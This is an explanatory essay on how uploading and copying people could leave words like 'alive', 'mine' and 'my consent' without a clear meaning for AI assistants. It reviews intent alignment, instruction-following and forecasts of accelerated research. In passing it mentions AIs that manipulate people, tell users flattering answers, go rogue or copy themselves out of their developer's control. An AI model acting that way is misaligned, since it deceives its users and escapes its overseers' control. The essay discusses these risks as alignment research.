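# Will new technology often leave people's words without a clear meaning, and how soon would AI assistants have to deal with it?

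## What it means for a concept to break down, and three ways to count the cases

AI assistants are programs that act on requests in ordinary language. They answer questions and draft letters, and some now spend money, run software and manage accounts for weeks at a time. They rely on it being clear what their users' words apply to. For example, when a user asks an assistant to pay the rent, both assume there is one flat, one landlord and one tenant.

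Some technologies would upset assumptions of this sort if they arrived. Philosophers most often discuss uploading, or whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed emulation of a particular person's brain on a computer. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and people disagree about how soon anyone could. If it happened, words such as "I", "survive", "die" and "my consent" might no longer apply in a single clear way. Copying, which means starting a second running version of the same mind, would add to the problem because there would then be two candidates for being the same person.

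Some people think the builders of AI assistants can set aside cases where new technology leaves a word without a clear meaning, because such cases are remote. Others expect transformative AI (AI that speeds up research and the economy enough to cause change at least as large as the industrial revolution) to make them routine soon after it arrives. Still others hold that smaller cases are already common. It is hard to judge between these views without knowing what counts as a case and what "rare" or "common" would mean.

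### What an assistant needs from its user's words

One influential goal for AI assistants is intent alignment, which Paul Christiano, who once ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, set out in 2018. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, he described an aligned AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". Because the definition concerns motive, an assistant can misunderstand an instruction and still be aligned. For example, it might buy apples for someone who prefers oranges because it honestly thought she wanted apples. It can also ask her, and Christiano expects a well-meaning assistant to weigh how much the decision matters to her against how annoying the question would be. He left other problems, such as working out which thing is actually right, outside the definition, partly because he thought them less urgent.

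In the apples case, the assistant can be wrong about what the user wants, because she does prefer oranges and would say so. More evidence therefore leads to better guesses, and good intentions lead, with time, to good service. Now suppose that "what she wants" has two equally good readings, and that nothing in her head or her history favours either. Then no single course of action is what she wants, so more evidence and more goodwill do not help the assistant, even though it is trying to do what she wants. Christiano regards the phrase "what H wants", where H is the person the AI works for, as more problematic than the word "trying".

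### One woman and two instructions

Suppose an AI assistant manages a woman's money, medical appointments and letters. She tells it "keep me alive whatever it costs" and "everything I own stays mine", and she means both instructions to hold for years, like a will or an advance medical directive.

For a long time nothing goes wrong. She gets a new hip, forgets most of her schooldays, changes her politics and moves to another country, but her body, memories, character and legal name stay together. Whichever of these "me" really refers to, the assistant identifies the same woman.

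Then she falls ill, and a clinic offers to scan her brain, which would destroy it, and to start an emulation from the recording. "Keep me alive" could now be a reason to accept the scan or to refuse it. If staying alive means that her memories and character continue, the scan is the treatment she asked for, and "whatever it costs" means that the assistant should buy it. If staying alive means that her living brain continues, the scan would kill her, and the same words mean that the assistant should keep her away from the clinic and spend the money on more weeks in hospital. "Mine" still has a clear meaning, since she is alive and owns her house. "I consent" is only partly clear. There is one living woman who can sign the form or refuse, but it is still unclear whether she would be agreeing to a treatment or to her own death.

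The assistant should ask her. But she may have no answer ready, because she has never had to choose between her brain and her memories when using the word "alive". Although the assistant seems to be asking what she meant, it is really asking her to decide something new.

She goes ahead, and once the emulation starts, "mine" no longer has a clear meaning. On one way of applying the word, the emulation owns the house, and the assistant should go on paying the bills from the same accounts. On the other, the owner has died, her heirs own the house, and letting the emulation spend her savings comes close to theft. The assistant also no longer knows whose wishes it should try to carry out, and intent alignment is defined partly in terms of "the person it works for". Asking the emulation no longer helps, because it has her memories and would sincerely believe that it is her whether or not she survived.

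Some months later the clinic starts a second copy, B, from the same record as the first, A. This is a problem even for someone who had accepted that the emulation is the woman. If A is the woman and B is the woman, then A is B, because identity is transitive. Yet A wants to sell the house and B refuses. "Everything I own stays mine" assumed one owner. "My consent" fails completely, because A's signature may or may not bind B. "Keep me alive" fails in a new way. If the hosting company proposes to switch off B, the assistant must either pay whatever it costs to keep B running or let B go because A is still there.

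### A test with four conditions

A word breaks down in a situation when all of the following hold:

1. At least two applications of the word fit, and a competent speaker could defend either.
2. The facts do not decide between them, including the facts about what the person had in mind.
3. Past usage does not decide between them, whether the community's or the person's own.
4. The assistant would act differently on each.

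On the day of the clinic's offer, the woman's "alive" meets all four conditions. It would fail to if she had spent years telling friends that an upload is a puppet of a dead person, because her own past usage would settle the matter and the assistant could turn the scan down. It would also fail to if the clinic had gone bankrupt before she replied, because the assistant would have nothing to decide, however long philosophers went on arguing about whether she would have survived. So breakdown depends on the speaker and the occasion, and it makes little sense to ask whether "alive" has broken down in general.

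Some more ordinary problems can look like a concept breaking down. One is missing information. After an earthquake, the woman doesn't know whether her brother is alive until a phone call settles it an hour later. Another is ambiguity. If she says "send it to Sam" and knows two Sams, she means the one she had in mind. On the day of the scan, though, she had neither theory of survival in mind, so her words can't be settled that way. A third is a change of mind. Last year she said "never sell the house" and this year she says "sell it". It may be delicate to work out which instruction stands, but her words were clear both times.

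Vagueness is the problem most similar to breakdown. If she says "keep the house warm", neither the facts nor English usage settles whether that means 19 degrees or 21, but the assistant can set the heating to 20 and nobody minds. Survival allows no comparable compromise. The border between vagueness and breakdown is not sharp, though. A vague word also meets all four conditions when it matters a great deal which side of the line a borderline case falls on and no compromise is available.

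A philosopher could dispute the claim that the facts do not decide whether the woman survives the scan. On the further-fact view, being the same person is something beyond brains, bodies and memories, so there is a true answer, but nobody could ever find it. Her case would then be one of missing information. This would make little difference to the assistant, which could not find an answer either way.

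### How far people really disagree

The example matters only if people disagree about the scan, and academic philosophers, at least, do. In *Philosophers on Philosophy*, Bourget and Chalmers (2023) report a survey they ran in October and November 2020. They invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 of them (23%) completed it. One question was about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain. Another was about a teletransporter that rebuilds the traveller out of new matter. The shares below show how many respondents accepted or leaned toward each answer, with the number of people in brackets.

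| Question | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind uploading | 27.5% (279) | 54.2% (551) | 18.4% (187) |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% (555) | 40.1% (631) | 24.8% (390) |

All survey respondents got the teletransporter question. Only a random sixth were required to answer the uploading question, and most of those who answered it had volunteered for extra questions, so the uploading figures may lean toward enthusiasts. Even so, an assistant that followed the majority of these philosophers would refuse the scan on behalf of the more than one in four who think it is a way to survive.

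Part of the split over uploading may be about a fact, whether a digital emulation would be conscious. On a separate question, 39.2% of respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 26.8% rejected it. If philosophers disagreed only about consciousness, the woman's problem would again be missing information. But the traveller who steps out of a teletransporter has an ordinary living brain, and philosophers divide more evenly on that case, with 35% favouring the view that the traveller survives and 40% the view that the traveller dies. On what makes someone the same person over time, 43.7% favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological one and 14.9% the further-fact view.

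Disagreement among experts does not prove that usage leaves a question open. The same philosophers split 66.9% to 18.9% between atheism and theism, and presumably either there is a God or there isn't. But in the teletransporter case everyone already knows the physical facts, including that the new body is made of new matter, and they still disagree. We would expect that if nobody had ever needed the word "survive" to cover such a case, so the disagreement is fairly good, though not conclusive, evidence that usage leaves this question open.

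The classic case of copying is Derek Parfit's thought experiment in which surgeons divide a person's brain and put each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have the original's memories and character. If only one transplant had succeeded, most of us would say that the person survived, and it would be strange if the success of the second meant that the person died. Yet the person cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other. In *Putting your money where your self is*, Woike, Collard and Hood (2020) summarise Parfit's conclusion that what matters in survival is psychological connectedness with the right kind of cause, rather than identity. A person can be connected in this way to two successors at once.

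Parfit assumed that ordinary people would refuse to place one person in two bodies. Weaver and Turri tested this in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, with six experiments on Americans recruited online. In one, 100 people read about a man, Derek, who has a teletransporter in his house on Earth. Half read that he uses it to visit his wife on Venus. The other half read that he wants to visit his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, and that a figure steps out in each place and is met with a hug. In the second group, 70% said that Derek hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets. In the first group, 86% said that he hugged only his wife.

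A second experiment, with 101 people, used a story close to Parfit's case, in which each half of Derek's brain went into a body that doctors had grown from his DNA. Here 73% said he hugged both women. Support looks weaker on other measures. Only 51% placed him in both recovery rooms, and average agreement that the two women had hugged the same Derek was 3.82 on a six-point scale, not significantly different from the midpoint of 3.5. The main result in the teletransporter stories held up when the two figures spent a week apart, and when one gained five pounds while the other lost five.

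So a majority of laypeople would probably tell the assistant that A and B are both the woman, which most philosophers would call a contradiction, and a large minority would give a different answer. The majority answer does not help the assistant decide what to do about the house, because if the woman is both A and B, she both wants to sell it and refuses to.

Woike and colleagues in effect studied the word "mine" when they asked 1,525 Americans, across two studies, to imagine a travel accident that splits them in two. Each successor gets some of the original's body, personality, memory, friends and possessions, and the rest from a random stranger. In the larger study, 821 people had to choose one successor to inherit an indivisible estate. Having the original's memory multiplied a successor's odds of inheriting by about 9.5, and having the personality by about 3.7, while having the possessions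 made no significant difference. The other group could divide $100,000 as they liked, and their most common answer was an equal split. Participants were polarised on whether they would be two people afterwards, with some agreeing strongly and a larger number disagreeing strongly.

That suggests that property follows memory, but this rule can't decide between A and B, who start from the same record. The study draws on Robert Nozick's theory that a person continues as their closest continuer. A small advantage, such as having started earlier, might break a tie in A's favour. If the clinic had started both copies at the same moment, neither would have that advantage, and on Nozick's view the woman would no longer exist, although either copy alone could have been her. Debts raise the same difficulty as houses. UC Santa Barbara's *When brain leaves body does identity move* describes a 2023 study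 by the psychologist John Protzko and colleagues on whether a person's obligations go with the mind or the body. The answer depended on whom they asked.

Many philosophers distrust thought experiments about personal identity. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* explains that experiments seem to confirm that people judge such cases inconsistently, which makes their verdicts look like products of cognitive bias. The worry is reasonable if the aim is to find the true theory of personal identity. But the inconsistency still matters to an assistant, because if a user's verdict changes with the wording of a case, the user's past usage doesn't settle whether the word applies.

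### Three meanings of "rare"

Someone who calls breakdown rare may mean that it affects a small share of the requests assistants receive, that few people will ever encounter a case, or that such cases account for a small part of what is at stake in using assistants. One of these claims can be true while another is false, as some invented numbers show.

Suppose that 10 million people make a billion requests a year to AI assistants. A million of these requests, from 100,000 people, depend on how to treat a digital replica, meaning an AI system built from a person's data to speak, look or decide like that person, without emulating the brain. For example, a man has told his assistant to show his letters only to his mother, and a replica of his mother asks to see them. Another hundred requests, each from a different person, concern decisions about uploading. All the figures here and in the table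 are made up to illustrate the arithmetic.

| | Replica requests | Upload decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Share of all requests | 0.1% | 0.00001% |
| Share of all people | 1% | 0.001% |
| Share misread | 2% | 5% |
| Loss per misreading | 1 | 10,000 |
| Total loss | 20,000 | 50,000 |

Upload decisions are ten thousand times rarer than replica requests but account for five sevenths of the loss. That share depends heavily on the loss assigned to each misread upload decision. At 4,000 per misreading, uploads and replicas would contribute equally, and at 1,000 the upload loss would total only 5,000. If nobody can upload during the year in question, the upload loss is zero whatever figure is assigned.

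"Misread" also needs defining, because if a word has really broken down, the assistant has no correct reading to miss. The most natural definition is that an assistant misreads a user when it acts on an application of her word that she would have rejected if shown both possible applications. An assistant can therefore misread her even when no fact settles what the word meant, and it can often avoid this by showing her both applications before acting.

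The count also depends on when it is made. The woman's two instructions were ordinary requests on the day she gave them, so a count of the words that had broken down by then would have left them out. Their wording broke down years later, at the clinic, while the assistant was still acting on the instructions.

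## The view that such cases are remote and can be set aside

The woman's assistant managed her affairs for years before a clinic offered to scan her brain, and in all that time her words gave it no trouble. Some people would set concept breakdown aside for now. They expect most assistants to have a long quiet stretch like hers, and they expect help to be available when it ends. Written out, their view has four premises:

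1. The technologies that would break words such as "I" and "survive" are far off.
2. In the meantime people ask assistants for narrow things, and these requests do not touch the broken words.
3. If a hard case does arise, the assistant can ask the person it works for.
4. Later and better assistants can take on whatever remains.

Christiano argued for the second and third premises, and Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher then at UC Berkeley, stated the fourth in 2018. Seth Herd's *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) relies mostly on the second and third. Joe Carlsmith's *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) defends the third and fourth, with one large exception. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he wrote the essay in his own name.

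None of the four argues outright for the first premise. They all recommend leaving at least some hard cases for later, but none gives as a reason that uploading is decades away. In 2018 Christiano put the chance of AI becoming "solidly superhuman" within 20 subjective years above one in three. Subjective years measure how much thinking and change happens, so 20 of them could take less calendar time if AI speeds things up. Carlsmith expects AI to make the world very different from ours, and he lists whole brain emulation among the things that safe AI systems might help people develop. The first premise is therefore more of a background assumption than a position with a known defender, but it matters because the other three premises are much easier to believe if uploading is a long way off.

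### Learning small things first

The main support for the second premise is an essay in which Christiano compared two ways of building an AI that "learns what I want". In the ambitious version, the AI learns what a person wants for the very long term, well enough to go on pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. In the narrow version, it learns what she is trying to do at the moment, such as get an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fix a software bug without creating new ones. A narrow learner may correct mistakes that she would recognise as mistakes, but it does not replace her short-term goals with wildly different ones that it thinks would serve her deeper values better.

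Christiano thought the ambitious project very hard because the AI would have to know what people want even where they are unsure and contradict themselves. It would then have to extend this to population ethics (how to value bringing more people into existence), to which kinds of creatures matter, and to technologies that nobody has foreseen. He doubted that "what I want" has a single answer in many of these cases, which is close to saying that the phrase has no clear meaning there. Where people's preferences are unsettled or inconsistent, he said, we should be happy if a narrow learner does at least as well as a human would. This is a modest standard, since a human carer at the clinic would not know what "alive" meant either.

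He gave three reasons to think narrow value learning can achieve more than it seems to. The first is that people have some clear working aims that stay the same when circumstances change, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources, and better understanding what they want. An AI could pursue these as ingeniously as it can without judging cases where people's intuitions conflict, or cases radically unlike its training, because it can keep collecting data and asking its users as things change. The result would be a corrigible assistant, one that keeps its user informed and in control and accepts correction. The second reason is that the AI could help people deliberate by catching their errors. The third is that people with good assistants might be able to make and carry out very sophisticated plans, so help with short-term goals would be enough.

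Much of the assistant's work for the woman, such as paying her bills, arranging her hip replacement and getting a second opinion, does not depend on any theory of survival. When the clinic makes its offer, an assistant that aims to keep her in control would put the decision to her, whatever "alive" means.

Christiano also conceded that anything short of the ambitious approach may not solve the problem we ultimately care about, because a sufficiently clever machine will make much better long-term plans than people do, and we will eventually want to use those plans. Uploading adds another reason, because "keeping the user in control" is a robust aim only while it is clear who the user is. Once A and B are both running, that aim is no more robust than "mine". A narrow learner also has to determine whether the woman has died, since its job is to help her with what she is doing now. If she has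 died, it should stop and hand over to her executor.

Uploading also raises a problem for the second reason. One reader objected to Christiano that human deliberation may be safe only because people are limited in what they can do to themselves. Someone might want to make himself completely certain that God exists before thinking further, find that he can't, and later be glad he couldn't. An emulation that could edit its own software might succeed.

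### Asking the person

Herd proposes AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can) whose main goal is to follow instructions. He calls the approach "do what I mean and check", and he compares the AI to a good employee. The first time she is asked for a report, she says what she will prepare and where the information will come from before she starts. She doesn't clear her boss's calendar for a month, even if she is sure that deep down he needs a holiday. If he tells her to open a European division, she brings him several plans to choose from, because each would close off different options for the company.

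Herd thinks this lets developers launch a powerful system without first solving ethics. Nobody knows what we want for the far future, but some near-term advances are much easier to agree on, and people can pursue those while they work on the hard questions. In his later *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), he says that instruction-following is developers' main target, and that he has become less confident that it is easy to achieve.

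Developers' published guidance also relies on asking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". OpenAI wants the model to work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask "as appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a general instruction to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions as a guideline, the level that gives way most easily to what the user seems to want. This is sensible for everyday work, since an assistant that checked everything would be of little use.

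The user in the desktop example knows whether he wants his files, but the woman at the clinic still has to make up her mind. I don't think this defeats the third premise, because she is the obvious person to decide, and once she has, the assistant knows what to do. But the premise does rely on her judging well in a situation unlike any she has been in.

Shah and Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has written about AI and philosophy for many years, disagreed about how well people do this. Shah expected quick intuitive value judgments to be "horribly wrong" outside familiar environments, but he was less sure this was true of explicit reasoning, which has already worked far from the conditions in which humans evolved. Dai replied that explicit reasoning can be wrong for a long time, and that some extremely persuasive arguments are probably false. A reader of Herd's proposal worried that when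 an answer can't easily be checked, an AI can tell people what they want to hear, and that telling it to be truthful may not help people who don't much want the truth. The answer to "Will I survive the scan?" is hard to check, and a dying woman has a strong reason to want it to be yes.

Carlsmith thinks that an AI which is unsure about a philosophical question can often "just ask us", but he lists three ways this can fail. The case may be too complicated for a human to understand, there may be no time to ask, or the way the AI explains the case may determine the answer. He is discussing superintelligent systems that are trying not to manipulate people whose reactions they can predict in detail, but the third problem can also arise with less capable assistants. Suppose a woman would say yes if her assistant told her that a clinic can move her mind to a computer, but no if it told her that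 the clinic would destroy her brain and start a program that remembers being her. The assistant would in effect make the decision by choosing which description to give. It can give her both, and I expect this would often be good enough, but she may still be swayed by whichever comes last.

### Is the hard part less urgent?

Even if asking sometimes fails, the problem might be small enough to set aside. In 2018 Christiano wrote that the problems outside his definition of alignment, such as working out which thing is right, were "much less urgent". Shah restated the division as one between an AI's motivation and its competence. He argued for solving motivation first, because an AI that is trying to help will make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction.

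Dai agreed that the split between motivation and competence was useful, but replied that it does not separate urgent problems from less urgent ones. He thought some competence problems were crucial, such as helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from manipulation by other AIs. He also worried that well-meaning AIs could give people so much power so quickly, or put them in such novel situations, that people's values "no longer give sensible answers". Concept breakdown is one way this could happen.

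Christiano agreed that the problem was real but said he ranked it below alignment for entirely quantitative reasons. If there is a one in three chance of superhuman AI within 20 subjective years, and alignment failures would then destroy about 20% of the value of the future, the expected loss is about 7%, or roughly 0.3% a year. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought the two risks were comparable, and put each above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in that period.

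These are rough guesses, and neither man claimed otherwise. They also cover the corruption of human values in general, so the part due to broken concepts would be smaller on either estimate. Their recommendations differed less than their estimates. Dai counted about 20 people working full-time on motivation and none on his problem, and said that even a risk ten times smaller deserved two. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one, so he would still have had somebody working on Dai's problem. He also withdrew the words "much less urgent", saying that a definition is a bad place to slip in priorities, though he still thought motivation contained the most urgent part.

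Christiano thought that working out how to deliberate well is fairly easy to postpone, because nobody needs the answer until they are deliberating, but that helping people avoid errors in deliberation might be more urgent. He also thought that we already have a reasonable idea of how to protect values from drifting, at least for people who care about it. In the extreme version, someone stays in a sealed environment, or even in cold storage, reflects at their own pace, and takes control of their resources when they are ready. This works only if we know who the resources belong to. If a company scans the person in cold storage and starts two emulations, that becomes unclear, as it did with the woman's house.

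Shah had another reason for putting motivation first. He expected a well-motivated AI to realise without much difficulty that it should help us understand our values and avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until we do. Dai asked how an AI could know which actions are high-impact before it knows what we value. Someone who is only slightly unsure of their values can avoid every action that would be disastrous under some plausible version of those values, but for someone who is very unsure, that may rule out almost every action. The rule gives no guidance at the clinic, because whatever the assistant does is irreversible. The scan would destroy the woman's brain, and without it she will die within weeks.

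### Leaving the rest to later AI

Shah gave the clearest statement of the fourth premise when Dai asked why so few researchers in machine-learning-based safety discussed whether human values can be trusted in unfamiliar conditions. He answered that people who hope to scale up safety alongside capabilities don't need to solve this now and "can outsource it to the future", which he thought more tractable than solving the whole problem at once. Dai accepted the reasoning but wanted researchers at least to acknowledge that the problem exists and someone will have to solve it. Shah agreed, and guessed that most of them would say in private that it was worth thinking about.

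Carlsmith gives the fullest recent version of this view. He argues that we need to take the next few steps well, and that the first is to build AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue. In his view, we don't have to solve questions such as consciousness and moral status now, or even know how we would solve them. An AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that killing people, lying about its motives or copying itself out of its developer's control is unwanted. He suggests we could then use those AIs to help with subtler questions, and gives policy on space colonisation as an example of one that might wait for them.

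He adds two reasons to think that the damage in the meantime would be limited. One is a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who argued that an AI maximising the number of paperclips would end up making borderline objects that it counted as paperclips and we did not. Carlsmith replies that a concept has to withstand only as much pressure as an AI actually puts on it, and that an AI which acts honestly puts less pressure on "honest" than one trying to be as honest as possible. This seems right to me, and it explains why the woman's first instruction was risky. "Keep me alive whatever it costs" leads the assistant to look for exactly the treatments that strain the meaning of "alive", whereas "Look after my health" would probably never have led it to the clinic.

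The other reason is that edge cases often matter less. If you value life and come across a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation, there may be no answer to whether it is alive, but whatever makes it a borderline case also gives you less reason to care about it. I'm not convinced that this applies to the woman. Nobody has a large stake in whether the pattern is alive, whereas she could lose everything or almost nothing, depending on whether the emulation would be her. Someone who agrees with Parfit could answer that she should care less about whether it is strictly her, because it will have her memories and character. That may be good advice, but she would have to be persuaded of it first, and most of the philosophers who answered the survey question on uploading thought that the emulation would not be her.

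Carlsmith gives the most developed recent case for deferring philosophical questions, but he makes a large exception for manipulation, a concept that has nothing to do with uploading. He thinks we don't yet understand well what counts as manipulating someone, that highly capable AIs would constantly face new cases of it, and that AIs systematically manipulating humans would be an existential catastrophe. The problem can't be left to later AIs, because people would already be relying on advanced AIs to do the research, and those AIs could manipulate them.

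Anthropic's guidance for its own models, *Claude's constitution* (2026), puts more weight on judgment than on asking. It says that rules often fail to anticipate every situation and that good judgment can adapt to new ones. Relying on judgment prepares a model for unfamiliar cases without listing them, so it fits the view that nobody needs to settle them in advance. It helps less when a word no longer has a clear meaning. A model with excellent judgment could see that there are two defensible ways to apply "alive" at the clinic, but if it picked one itself, it would be making the woman's decision for her.

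### Which premises would be enough alone

The first premise would be enough for any request that is finished before uploading arrives. If a woman asks for a train ticket today, a clinic that opens in 2070 won't make her request unclear. The premise does not cover standing instructions, which are meant to hold for years, such as a will or a trust, because the assistant may still be acting on them when the clinic opens. It also doesn't cover digital replicas, which don't require a brain scan.

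Even if the second premise is entirely true, it is not enough to set these cases aside, because it concerns how many requests involve words without a clear meaning, not how much is at stake in them. What people ask assistants is an empirical question, and the answer would describe only the present.

The third argument would be the strongest if asking always worked, because it would then not matter when uploading arrived or how common the cases were. But asking works only as long as there is one person who can decide, so it fails with A and B, who disagree about the house. The best repair is probably to ask earlier. Before the scan, the assistant could ask the woman who should own the house, and which copy should speak for her if there are ever two. Her answers would settle a good deal, much as a will does, but only if the assistant saw the problem coming. Dai later pressed Shah on whether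 a narrow learner would know when it needed to ask.

The fourth premise depends on the others, because later assistants can help only with decisions that are still open when they arrive. Until then, either no hard cases must come up or asking must deal with the ones that do. The premise about asking depends in turn on the others. If hard cases are rare, it is practical for assistants to stop and ask about each one, and if better assistants are coming, it is less worrying that asking sometimes fails.

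This makes the view stronger than any of its parts, but three of the four premises depend on the pace of change. Herd says his approach suits a slow takeoff, with months or years between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it, and would be much less workable in a fast one. Christiano noted that AI might make problems about values serious sooner without speeding up the work on solving them. If change comes quickly, uploading may arrive early, people will start asking about it, and there will be less time for better assistants to appear. The view would then depend on the third premise alone, when copies of people may already have made it unclear whom to ask.

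## The view that transformative AI would soon make such cases routine

On a second view, AI will take away most of the time that people who would set concept breakdown aside are counting on. The argument has five steps:

1. AI that can replace human researchers would compress decades of technological progress into a few years.
2. Some of the new technologies would strain words such as "I", "survive" and "my consent".
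3. People would want those technologies enough for them to spread.
4. People would handle them through their AI assistants.
5. So assistants would meet words without a clear meaning every day.

Different writers argue for different steps. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, argue that progress would speed up. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2021 that copies of people could follow and that making them would be profitable. Wei Dai gave a reason to expect that people would not have settled what their words mean beforehand. The last two steps have had less attention, although the claim that such cases would arise daily depends on them.

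### How a century of progress could fit into a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort, the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity, grows by about 4% a year. The paper measures AI research effort by how many remote human researchers would be needed to do the same work. The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these let companies run about 25 times as many equally capable AI systems each year as the year before, an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times the human growth rate.

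Growth in AI research effort hardly affects the total while AI does a small share of the world's research. It matters once AI effort equals human effort, a point MacAskill and Moorhouse call parity and think is fairly likely within a decade or two. From then on, total effort grows nearly as fast as AI effort.

They then ask how much research effort would have to grow to produce a century of progress in a decade. Their model, which comes from growth economics, has two kinds of diminishing returns: each discovery makes the next one harder, and researchers who work at the same time get in each other's way. In this model, research effort has to rise about 600-fold in ten years, nearly doubling every year. They compare this with two scenarios for the decade after parity.

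| Growth per year after parity | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 2x |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5x | 5x |
| Computing power for running models | 2x | 2.5x |
| AI research effort | 5x | 25x |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

In the conservative case, parity arrives just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and AI does not speed up its own improvement. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, which in the model produces more than three hundred years of progress at today's rate. Ten million-fold growth in effort produces only about three times as much progress as 600-fold growth because, under diminishing returns, progress depends more on how many times effort doubles than on how large it gets. Effort doubles a little over nine times in 600-fold growth and about 23 times in ten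 million-fold growth.

The model's weak point is that it treats research as pure thinking. Research also needs laboratories, and drug trials take time however fast the thinking goes. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by raising the requirement from roughly 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Their conservative case, fivefold growth for ten years, gives about ten million-fold, which is still a thousand times more than required. (One passage gives the figure as ten billion-fold, which does not fit that growth rate.) They think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, unless people agree to slow down. All of this is conditional on AI reaching parity, and whether AI is speeding up research yet is a separate question.

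### Faster progress in what?

MacAskill and Moorhouse answer the worry about laboratories partly by noting that their claim concerns average progress. They say that even if medicine and high-energy physics made no progress, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could add up to a century's worth. This is a fair reply about the average, but it weakens the link to uploading, because a hundred years' worth of theorems proved by AI by 2040 would not make anyone less sure what "alive" meant.

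Karnofsky's *Digital People FAQ* describes four parts to uploading someone as a "digital person", his term for a detailed computer simulation of a specific person. Neuroscientists have to observe and describe the key details of what a brain is doing. Programmers have to write software that simulates those details, run it on a computer, and provide a simple virtual body and surroundings. Karnofsky expects the neuroscience to be the hard part and says we seem nowhere near it today, but he thinks digital people could come within decades because advanced AI could speed up science in general.

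Studying brains involves slow and expensive experiments, the kind of research that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to speed up least. But they argue that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth using millions of years' worth of AI thinking to design the best ones, and robots could later run them in parallel. So faster research would probably bring uploading closer, but uploading might arrive late in the accelerated decade, or not during it at all.

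MacAskill and Moorhouse do list minds that can be copied among the challenges of that decade. They ask what counts as death for a digital being that can branch into several copies and be restarted from an old recording with its memories intact. But they are writing mainly about AI systems, which can be copied without advances in neuroscience. Their question is therefore mainly about what "die" means for a machine, and the woman who asked her assistant to keep her alive can still use the word about herself as before.

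### Why copying people might pay

Popular stories about uploading are mostly about escaping death, which Karnofsky thought was "small potatoes" compared with what copying would do to work. A digital version of an engineer with a hard problem could make hundreds of copies of itself, have each try a different approach, and keep the one that succeeds. The others could retire to a pleasant virtual life and run very slowly, which takes little computing power. Computers could also run the copies much faster than a living brain. More workers could build more computers, which would run more workers. Karnofsky thought the economy, which now doubles every few decades, might come to double every year or month.

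Karnofsky also expected copying to transform social science. Experimenters can't easily find New Yorkers who will let a coin toss decide whether they move to Chicago, but they could pay New Yorkers to make copies that move there. Any copy that regretted moving could later replace itself with a fresh copy of the New York version. He noted that this raises questions about personal identity, but set them aside because the experiment works as long as some people are happy to take part. An assistant could not do the same, because if the Chicago copy said "I want to go home", the assistant would have to know whether the copy wanted to travel back to New York or to be replaced.

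The economist Robin Hanson wrote a book about an economy of emulated workers. In it, managers speed up some teams and slow down others so that every part of a project finishes on time. Workers make copies of themselves for short tasks, and competition between copies pushes wages down towards the cost of running them. Karnofsky found the book too specific in many places and did not expect a real world of digital people to look much like it, but he thought it showed how radical the technology could be.

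Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive before other software could do most human jobs. The argument that AI would bring uploading reverses that order. If AI that replaces researchers makes uploading possible, such AI will already be on sale when the first uploading clinic opens, and an employer who can rent an AI engineer by the hour will have little reason to pay for a scan of a human one. A copy would also be an expensive employee in Karnofsky's scenario, where a digital person has full legal rights, a bank account and a prepaid contract with a server company, meant to last until at least a hundred years after the original's birth. One of his readers, who expected uploading to come a couple of decades after powerful AI, similarly objected that by then AI would already be doing a lot of the work at which digital people were supposed to excel.

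This seems to remove cheap labour as a motive for copying, at least for most jobs, but other motives would remain. The most obvious is the wish to survive. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people become much more willing to pay for longer lives as they get richer, and a century of progress in a decade should make them richer. A second motive is distrust of other machines. One commenter on *alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that if something is going to become powerful, a model of oneself would satisfy one's values much better than an "external alien thing". Some people also hope to be among the first emulations so they can influence the rules for the rest.

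But the wish to survive would spread uploading less widely than cheap labour would have done, for two reasons. First, Karnofsky expects a world with digital people to have medicine that cures ageing, and someone with a healthy body has much less reason to have her brain scanned. A clinic would have many customers if it opened ten years before the cure, but few if it opened ten years after. Second, a person who wants to survive needs only one running version. The woman in the hospital bed had a reason to want A, the first emulation, but none to want B, who would claim her house. So if survival is the main motive, "survive" and "die" would often lose their clear meaning, but "mine" and "my consent" would do so less often, because they become unclear mainly when there are two claimants. A wish for power would make them unclear more often, since someone who wants influence gains from having many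 copies.

Early customers would also have unusual beliefs about survival. A man who has said for years that an upload would be him has made clear what he means by "survive", so his assistant can book the scan without hesitating. Other people's assistants would face the difficulty. For example, his daughter might think he is dead and ask her assistant to arrange the funeral and claim the inheritance, while the upload phones her to object.

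Karnofsky's answer to whether a digital copy of him would be him was "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much." The question does matter to the daughter's assistant, but Karnofsky could reasonably give it little weight because he was asking how digital people would change the world, which they would do whether or not anyone identified with a copy.

### Change that outruns people's judgment

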